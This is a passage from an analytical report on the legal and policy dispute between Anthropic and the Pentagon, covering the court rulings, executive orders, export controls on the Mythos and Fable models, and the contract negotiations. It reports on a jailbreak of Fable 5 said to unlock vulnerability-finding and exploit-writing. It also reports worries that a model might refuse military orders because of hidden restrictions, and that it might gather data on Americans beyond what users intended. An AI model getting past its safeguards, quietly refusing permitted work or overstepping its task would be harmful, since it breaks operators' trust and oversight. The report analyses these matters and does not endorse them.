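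Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a mapping program and states in the contract that the program will not plot routes through certain areas. Because the company controls the program and limits what it does, this could be a supply-chain risk under the majority's definition, although the Pentagon would still have to find that the risk was significant and that exclusion was necessary. Henderson thought these conditions would do little to protect suppliers. She wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

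The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, shared her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers.

### How far the two courts disagree

Lin and Katsas do not necessarily disagree about the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, the narrower statute. Section 3252 covers subversion by an "adversary", while the other statute covers manipulation by "any person". An open refusal to remove a contract term can fall outside the first and within the second, so the same facts can make a designation unlawful under Section 3252 but lawful under the other statute.

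The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile, because both courts applied the same First and Fifth Amendments to designations that Hegseth signed on the same day. Lin found that he had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington found that he had excluded it for refusing a contract clause.

There is evidence for each view. At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused the clause, and he set a deadline for accepting it, which supports Katsas. But if the clause was the only reason, Michael had no need to list the company's dealings with the press among the factors that had raised the risk, and Hegseth had no need to write about its rhetoric. Both motives could also have played a part. That was enough for Anthropic to win in Lin's court, because once the company had shown that its speech was a substantial reason, the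 government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

Lin also considered more than the majority did. She reviewed the designation together with two angry posts, a government-wide ban and an attempted boycott by private companies, and it is easier to see punishment in that combination than in a formal decision about the Pentagon's own purchases. The majority said that national security assessments call for "more deference" to the government, while Lin wrote that even "maximum deference" could not save a finding with so little support.

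### The four users after the rulings

The Treasury analyst who lost access to Claude in March is in the strongest position. Anthropic won every claim against the Treasury and other agencies except the one about presidential power, and the Section 4713 designation does not apply to the Treasury. Neither the president's post nor the Pentagon's finding now prevents the analyst from using Claude to summarise reports, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent may still choose another product for ordinary reasons. Anthropic did not sue the Justice Department, so an analyst doing the same work there would have no such judgment to rely on.

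The National Security Agency gained much less. It no longer has to follow the Presidential Directive or the Section 3252 designation, but as part of the Pentagon it remains subject to the other designation and cannot sign a new contract with Anthropic while that is in force. The Pentagon's revised deadline for phasing out existing systems was 29 September, four days after the ruling in Washington, so the agency would now need an exemption to keep using an older Claude system. Lin's judgment does not remove that need, because she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

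The ban remains in practice for defence contractors using Claude on Pentagon work. The majority approved excluding Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, whether the Pentagon or "its contractors" put it there. That plainly covers a contractor that builds Claude into software for the military. It is still less clear whether the exclusion covers a programmer who only uses Claude to help write the code. The government's view is that it does, and few companies will want to challenge that after the September ruling.

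Now that Lin has struck down the Hegseth Directive, the same contractor can use Claude to run an airline's help desk. It can also use Claude on work for civilian agencies, if those agencies agree.

### The appeals

At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal of Lin's preliminary injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it did in September. The appeal matters less now because Lin's August judgment replaced the injunction. The government would have to overturn that judgment to restore the wider ban she struck down, including the president's order to the civilian agencies that Anthropic sued. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the judgment.

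On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three D.C. Circuit judges to reconsider or, failing that, for all of the court's active judges to rehear the case en banc. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

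Courts grant few petitions for rehearing by the full court, but this one has better prospects than most because Henderson's dissent shows that the question is close and the ruling could affect every company that sells technology to the government. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when his article appeared on 20 November.

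If the judges agree to a rehearing, they will ordinarily cancel the September judgment while they reconsider. The designation would still apply to the National Security Agency and the contractor until the full court struck it down, a court suspended it or Hegseth withdrew it. It was in force from March to September without a judgment upholding it.

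## What agencies received after April

Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance on Anthropic, but none had appeared seven weeks later, on 17 June 2026, the last date for which there is direct reporting. None appears to have become public since, though OMB can instruct agencies by email, and an email sent in the second half of the year could have gone unreported. Agencies instead received two presidential documents that do not name Anthropic. A few cybersecurity and intelligence teams also got access to Mythos, but some soon lost access to the newest version.

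### The delay in May

The White House plan was growing in early May. Officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order about vetting new models, and people involved told Axios to expect an agreement within weeks. The White House cyber office was also working on rules that would require the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state or local governments used them. Such rules could have been worse for Anthropic than no guidance, because the department that had blacklisted it would have tested its models before any civilian agency could use them.

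The work then slowed. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), published on 13 May, reported that the White House had no agreed position. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested safety reviews like an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines), and his colleagues had to retract the idea. One industry source thought the administration might not decide anything until Trump returned from a summit in Beijing.

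Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was responding too slowly to the danger Mythos posed to banks and other critical infrastructure, according to anonymous officials who spoke to E&E News. The two men also disagreed about who was responsible for what. Cairncross runs the White House office that agencies expected to tell them how to use Mythos.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and several technology executives had reportedly phoned him to object, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

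The president signed a version of the executive order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, although headlines called it scaled back. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), noted two notable differences: the government would get a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, instead of up to 90, and officials would also have to consult the commerce secretary. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

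Neither change concerned the ban on Anthropic. If the draft Axios heard about in April included a passage on the company, that passage was probably removed before the argument with the industry in late May.

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention Anthropic, the supply-chain risk designation, the Presidential Directive or OMB's instruction. It covers agencies' access to advanced models in a single clause.

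In that clause, Trump gave the secretary of homeland security 30 days, until 2 July, to issue directives and guidance through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. One purpose was to "facilitate access" to security tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The clause covers federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators such as community banks and rural hospitals.

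A covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities exceed a threshold. Officials had 60 days to design the tests and set the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. Mythos would be an obvious candidate. But an official who wanted to buy it could not have relied on the clause for permission, because CISA still had to decide what was appropriate. The order also preserves the powers the law gives agency heads, including Hegseth's power to exclude a supplier under Section 4713.

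Trump did not revoke his February post either. This mattered most at agencies outside Lin's injunction, such as the Justice Department. Officials there now had one presidential instruction to stop using Anthropic and another to favour advanced models generally, and they could obey both by choosing OpenAI.

OMB received two small jobs. CISA had to consult OMB's director about the directives, and the director had to look for grant money for AI that finds software flaws.

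The rest of the order sets up a voluntary arrangement with AI companies. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. Testing does not have to involve a purchase, so the National Security Agency might be able to examine a new Anthropic model this way even though the Pentagon's designation prevents the agency from buying one. That would help officials judge what the model can do, but it would not give them long-term use of it.

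### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), for agencies that do national security work. It may be closer to the "executive action" that Axios' sources said could reduce tension with Anthropic. On 30 April, Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026) described a draft memorandum that officials had been writing for months. The draft urged national security agencies to use several AI suppliers and addressed some of the issues in the Anthropic dispute. NSPM-11 appears to be the finished version.

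Parts of the document could help Anthropic, because an official who wanted Claude could have quoted them. Trump wrote that the best models should be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt models from several companies.

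But in another part of the memorandum, Trump told the heads of these agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors. Under one of those policies, no company may be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that people depend on for their missions, or to make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval.

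The memorandum names no company, but the Council on Foreign Relations noted that observers largely saw the termination clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The clause repeats much of what Emil Michael had written about the company in March. It may not cover Anthropic, because the company says it cannot disable or change a model that the Pentagon already has. The Pentagon could answer that a contractual limit is also a way to prevent use.

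The memorandum also allows waivers. An agency head may keep working with such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, for instance to test a model, share information about threats or support an essential mission. The agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

The waiver comes closest, of everything Trump signed in June, to a way to "get around" a ban. But it applies only to the memorandum's own instruction to end contracts, so the National Security Agency would still have needed Hegseth to narrow or withdraw the Section 4713 designation before it could sign a new contract with Anthropic. The Central Intelligence Agency did not need that change because it is not part of the Pentagon, although Trump's February post still applied to it.

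The Treasury analyst who used Claude to summarise financial reports neither gained nor lost anything, because the termination clause concerns national security systems, which do not include ordinary office software.

### Agencies that were still waiting

On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported, citing five anonymous sources, that senior technology officials at several agencies were frustrated with Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director. Some officials did not understand why they had no access to Mythos, while others wanted to know how they were supposed to use it to scan their networks. "Nobody briefed us," one person said. Anthropic had held briefings for agency technology chiefs in early May, when the government had given no guidance.

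Eight weeks had passed since OMB's Gregory Barbaccia told departments by email to expect more information on Mythos "in the coming weeks". Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef* listed the recipients as officials at the Departments of Defense, the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State.

One of the five people spoke of a "general prohibition" on any further dealings with Anthropic, and said that technology chiefs "are arbitrarily blocked" while private companies use the models. If that is accurate, something besides the designations was keeping civilian agencies from using Mythos in June. It could have been the OMB instruction that Axios mentioned in April, still in force, or a temporary hold while the cyber director's office worked out safeguards. Lin's injunction might not have ruled out such a hold, because it restored the products agencies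 had been using before the ban, and Mythos Preview came later. But only one person described the prohibition, and the article does not establish who imposed it or whether it was in writing.

The lack of direction made adoption uneven. Intelligence agencies already had Mythos, while several civilian technology chiefs had decided they could not wait for it. They were working with companies to learn about flaws sooner, patch them faster and automate more of the repairs, all of which they would have needed to do even with Mythos.

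Another of the five people was less critical, saying Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet" because an agency still has to check every flaw the model reports and decide what to do about it, and some agencies were better prepared for that than others. The same person said the cyber director's office had argued for wider access in some cases. The office did not comment. Several of its senior officials, including the head of policy, were planning to leave.

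Anthropic had left CISA out of the first release of Mythos in April. On 11 June, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials had considered having CISA scan other agencies' networks with the model. Those agencies would then have benefited from Mythos without each having to buy it or decide whether it was allowed to.

CISA had received full access to Mythos Preview by mid-June 2026, according to a US official and a second person cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (17 June 2026). The official said the cyber director's office had not yet set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model.

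CISA seems to have started using Mythos anyway. By July, a CISA team that tests other agencies' security was using it to scan government software and had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, according to an anonymous source cited by CPO Magazine. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, and the source did not give a figure or say which agencies had written the software.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

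Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company's other models were unaffected. Mythos Preview therefore stayed available, and CISA could keep using it.

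The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could be serious because the model had the same abilities as Mythos 5 and was suitable for public release only because of its safeguards. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Amazon's cloud division owns at least 10% of Anthropic, so the complaint is hard to dismiss as a rival's attack.

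Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood what the technique could do. The company said that in a demonstration it had watched, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked broadly, though it conceded that somebody probably would one day.

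The two sides described very different things. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports of a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them. Commerce's letter to Anthropic gave no details, so outsiders have had little evidence to judge by.

The legal basis was also unusual. Commerce relied on a 2018 export law and on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power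 over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for addressing that concern by requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

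Ten days earlier, Trump had stated in his executive order that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing. Commerce was using a different law, so it did not formally contradict him. But AI companies could see that the government had a compulsory option if it disliked the results of the voluntary one. In an Axios (2026) interview published on 19 June, Trump said he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat the week before, but suggested that relations had since improved.

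Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The order still applied to Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

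On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, writing on X, "A license is no longer required" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July (Fortune, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and later models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

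The government also pressed Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so. This suggests the episode was not simply more punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. The government did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order afterwards. Still, Commerce was worried about who might misuse Anthropic's models, while the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use. None of the reported June commitments dealt with the Pentagon's objection.

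### Why parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5

The export order, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off some American intelligence staff from Mythos 5. National Security Agency analysts learned on a Friday in June that they would lose access, according to one of two anonymous people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

The immediate cause was that Anthropic had withdrawn the model from all its users. A US official said the agency's red teams lost access too because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. Red teams attack the agency's own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The official's explanation is third-hand, as he or she gave it to The Economist's defence editor, who posted it on X. The second person told Defense One that the agency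 might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

The same post corrected a claim by Senator Mark Warner, who had said that General Joshua Rudd, the agency's director, told him Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to the official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd, who was describing an authorised test of internal networks. This account leaves unclear how well Mythos did in the test.

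Project Glasswing may explain how the agency could use Mythos despite the Section 4713 designation. If the agency's red teams received the model free through the programme, there may have been no purchase for the designation to block. The government has not publicly confirmed this.

This kind of access is easy to lose. In court, Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch off a model the military depended on, and Anthropic had replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic was referring to copies of Claude that the Pentagon had tested and installed. These analysts evidently got Mythos 5 in some other way, because they lost it after Anthropic withdrew it. This somewhat supports Michael's general worry about depending on a supplier, although Anthropic withdrew the model only because another part of the government had ordered it to restrict access.

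Commerce's letters removed the legal obstacle by the end of June. Axios saw the letter of 26 June but did not report which organisations were on the list. It is not publicly known whether the red teams got Mythos 5 back.

### Lutnick and Michael in September

On Tuesday 1 September, five days after Lin's final ruling, Axios' Mike Allen asked Lutnick whether he trusted Dario Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick replied. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) called this a remarkable turnaround and noted that another Anthropic co-founder, Tom Brown, was taking a bigger part in the company's dealings with the White House.

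That Thursday, Michael responded on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon "and for the Defense Industrial Base", the companies that supply the military. The Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

The two men's statements differed in tone but could both be true, although a Bloomberg story, published by the Deccan Chronicle as *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026), presented them as a disagreement. Lutnick had imposed the June export controls and lifted them after Anthropic accepted his conditions, so "what we asked" most naturally refers to those conditions. As commerce secretary, he has no power over a Pentagon designation.

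Michael was right that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, although the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) contrasted his statement with Lin's decision. Lin had set aside only the designation under Section 3252. The designation under Section 4713 was still in force, and the appeals court in Washington upheld it three weeks later. Michael did not explain that there had been two designations, or that the remaining one leaves military suppliers free to use Claude in their other business. A contractor who read only his post might have thought the ban was wider than it was.

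Neither man mentioned civilian agencies. A Treasury official could take some comfort from a Cabinet member's statement in an interview that the administration trusted Anthropic, but could not put that statement in a purchasing file as an instruction.

### Which agencies are known to use Anthropic's models

Most of the public evidence on agency use dates from before August:

| Users | What they are known or reported to have | Latest evidence |
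|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies under Lin's orders | Anthropic products they used before the ban | Government statement to the court, April |
| NASA | Had begun to deploy Mythos | News reports cited in Lin's August ruling |
| CISA | Mythos Preview, reportedly in use on government software | Anonymous sources, June and July |
| Other civilian agencies that wanted Mythos | No consistent access and no clear directions | Anonymous sources, 10 June |
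| National Security Agency | Possibly earlier versions of Mythos; some staff lost Mythos 5 | Anonymous sources, late June |
| Other intelligence agencies | Some have Mythos, version and agencies not named | Anonymous sources, 10 June |
| The rest of the Pentagon | Older Claude systems, due for removal by 29 September unless exempt | Revised removal order, April |

The agencies in the first row have the firmest position, but the government's April statement does not show how many of their employees resumed using Claude.

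Access to Mythos seems to have depended on individual arrangements with Anthropic. CISA and the National Security Agency specialize in security and could start using the model without detailed instructions. An ordinary department needed the guidance Axios described more than they did, because it had to work out whether it was allowed to use Mythos, on which systems, and who would deal with the flaws the model found. The Treasury wanted the model in April, and its secretary was pressing for a faster response to Mythos, but there is no public confirmation that the Treasury received it.

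## The contract dispute that guidance could not settle

Most civilian government work, such as summarising financial reports at the Treasury, does not involve autonomous weapons. The White House could therefore have issued guidance letting civilian agencies use Claude again without resolving the original dispute over whether Anthropic may forbid the military to use Claude for such weapons.

The lawsuits cannot settle the dispute either. In its appeal brief, Anthropic says it is not trying to make the Pentagon sign a contract, and that if the two sides cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". Even a complete victory in court would leave the Pentagon without an agreement for new versions of Claude. The two sides would still have to agree on a few lines of text that Dario Amodei and Emil Michael argued over for three months.

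### The emails of December to March

Their emails became public on 30 June 2026 as part of the court record. The emails begin on 4 December 2025, about three months after the Pentagon started asking for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept the two limits. Judge Lin's history of the negotiations does not list the restrictions Anthropic dropped.

The talks went wrong early. In December, Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael later told the court that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic for an exception, apparently referring to this conversation.

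Anthropic denies that it ever asked for an approval role, but its account and Michael's may describe the same remark. Lin understood Michael to be talking about an offer to make exceptions, which Anthropic could have meant as a sign of flexibility. But an exception that depends on a phone call is of little use when there are only minutes to act, and Michael took the offer to mean asking a company's permission with missiles in the air.

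The obvious remedy was to write the exception into the contract beforehand, for instance by allowing missile defence. Amodei seems to have proposed such a distinction, because Michael rejected one, writing that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". Amodei replied by restating the same two limits. On 15 January he explained them in detail, writing that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

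In his emails, he gave a reason for the surveillance limit that he emphasized less in public. Besides arguing that the law was out of date, he warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which quotes him. For example, an intelligence officer might ask Claude to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, and Claude, working on its own, might also compile files on the Americans among them, even though the officer had not set out to spy on them.

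Michael called the proposed limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses. Amodei thought some of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. In a 15 February email published in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

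He was less hopeful eleven days later, after Hegseth's ultimatum. He told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He objected that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a contract allowing everything lawful would allow that too.

The final disagreement may have been very narrow. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Amodei wrote in a leaked staff memo that the Pentagon had proposed deleting a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data" near the end of the talks. Coinlive is a weak source for such an important detail, but the detail fits the rest of the record. Amodei's main public example of dangerous surveillance was the government buying Americans' data in bulk and having AI analyse it. Without the clause, the contract might still have limited some surveillance, but not this use.

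The emails continued after Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February. On the morning of 4 March, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick new draft, sent back revised wording, and wrote that the sides were "very close" and that he was "running out of time". Lin does not quote the revised wording in her ruling, so readers cannot tell from it which side had changed its position.

Anthropic received the formal notices that day, and The Information published Amodei's memo, in which he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The next day, Amodei said publicly that he had been having "productive conversations" with the Pentagon. Michael responded that there was "no active" negotiation, Fortune (2026) reported.

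Three weeks later, many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei still believed the two sides had been "within inches" of a deal and wanted to revive the talks, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). Some government leaders also privately wanted Anthropic's AI for fighting and for cyber defence. But Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses", so the two sides could be one phrase apart in their drafts and still disagree about whether Anthropic could forbid any use.

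Michael also held shares in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to Guardian and ProPublica reports that The Next Web cites. The Pentagon brought xAI onto its classified networks after the break with Anthropic. Michael denied favouring any company and said of the AI suppliers, "I want all of them", in a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) covered. The emails made public so far do not show that the shares affected his position, and Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" language for every supplier.

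### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified use on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. It accepted "all lawful purposes" and said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly what it had refused Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses. The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is narrower than Anthropic's ban because it does not cover weapons for which no such requirement exists. The Pentagon could also widen what the clause allows by changing its own policy.

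OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, and that later changes will not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but not for "applicable law", "Department policy" in general or the surveillance rules it lists. Another clause in the contract may fix all of these as of a set date, but The Intercept (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the contract itself.

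The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to leave room for some constrained monitoring, and otherwise required compliance with existing law. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

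This addition addresses the practice Amodei had warned about. It also shows that by early March the Pentagon was willing to sign a contract restricting its use of data it can legally buy. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out Amodei's other worry, that an AI system might collect information on Americans without being asked. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits.

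OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards than on these clauses. Its models run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone, and OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, can update it, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. It says this lets it check for itself that the Pentagon respects the limits. But keeping models in the cloud does not rule out autonomous weapons, because a model in a data centre could choose targets for a drone that has a working connection. Preventing that would depend on OpenAI's software and staff detecting it.

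Google's agreement also allows "all lawful purposes" in classified settings, and Google, like OpenAI, claims to respect the two limits, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. The agreement's text does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it contains a binding restriction or a statement of intent, or whether Google is relying only on its confidence in existing law.

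| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | The military may use Claude within Anthropic's usage policy | All lawful purposes | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | The contract bans mass surveillance | The contract bans intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | Google says it respects the limit |
| Autonomous weapons | The contract bans lethal autonomous warfare | The contract bans directing them where law or policy requires human control | Google says it respects the limit |
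| Technical safeguards | Anthropic cannot see or block the military's use | Cloud only, with safety software that OpenAI runs | Not public |
| Evidence | Court record | Clauses that OpenAI chose to publish | Axios' description |

The comparison with OpenAI is awkward for the Pentagon because, on paper, OpenAI has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI has said publicly that it keeps "full discretion" over safety software on the system the military uses, while Anthropic cannot reach the Claude models on the military's classified systems.

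The Pentagon could reply that it worries more about how a supplier would use its power than about how much it has. OpenAI had accepted the principle that the law sets the limits, and Anthropic had not. If so, the dispute is mostly about principle and trust, and much less about what either company can technically do. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not have been designated a supply-chain risk, asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company, and said it did not know why Anthropic could not accept them.

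### Running Claude on the old terms

Because no new contract replaced them, the old terms continued to apply to the Claude systems the military already had. Axios' source said in April that both sides found those terms too restrictive, which fits with Anthropic's offer to remove most of its restrictions as part of a new agreement. When the talks failed, the Pentagon lost that concession and was left with more restrictions than it would have had under the offer it rejected.

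The Pentagon was also not receiving the latest updates. Since Claude changes only when a new model replaces it, the military apparently had the same model in April as before the dispute. That model would still work as well as before, but it would fall behind as others improved, including those of the Pentagon's other suppliers and its adversaries.

This mattered because, as Axios reported in March, the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran. Fortune wrote that AI was helping the military identify potential targets there. The officials who wanted Anthropic back believed the company was a big reason the United States was, they estimated, six to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence. The United States would quickly lose that lead if the military kept using an old model.

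On the other hand, the freeze meant the Pentagon would install no future versions, so Anthropic could not hide a new restriction in one, the danger the Pentagon's lawyers later stressed.

The arrangement was meant to be temporary. At a hearing on 30 July, a government lawyer said the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Anthropic's products and would finish by 30 September, according to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. If the Pentagon met that deadline, the old terms now apply only to exempt systems, and the two sides would need a new contract.

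### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's main argument is that the elected president and Congress, rather than Amodei, should set the rules for surveillance and war. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael argued the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI. By this argument, Congress should close any gaps in surveillance law, because a company that closes them by contract is making policy for the whole country, and another company could use the same power for ends that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

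Anthropic's best reply is that it only decides what to sell. The Pentagon can buy another product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. This reply was fairly weak in February because Claude was then the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work, and a supplier that nobody can replace has power over its customer. The reply has become much stronger since the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI and Google and brought in xAI.

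The Pentagon's second argument is that Claude may be unreliable in combat. A government lawyer told Lin in July that a soldier can take a rifle apart to check how it was made, but nobody can do that with a frontier AI model. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that he described such models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. The military might discover a restriction hidden in a new version only when Claude refused an order, and people could die as a result.

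The government thought that a question an Anthropic executive had reportedly asked about a military operation showed a corporate moral judgement that the company might build into a later model. The military needs to know beforehand that a supplier will not do this, and a company that insists on its own limits in the contract gives it some reason for doubt.

Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, answered that all this is true of every frontier developer, and repeated the company's point that a saboteur would have signed quietly. That answers the charge of sabotage well, but it is weaker against the milder worry that a company with strong convictions might, openly and in good faith, train a model that is too reluctant to help in war. The "all lawful uses" clause would not remove that worry either, because it covers only what the military may ask of Claude.

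Another objection to limits set by suppliers is practical. A military system may combine software from dozens of companies. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would need a lawyer to work out what the whole system was allowed to do, and vague terms such as "mass surveillance" would make this harder. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a supplier whose product its missions depend on. Anthropic can reply that it had only two limits left, and that Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which its restrictions had obstructed an operation. That is reassuring about past operations, but the Pentagon was planning for uses it had not yet tried.

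### The case for Anthropic

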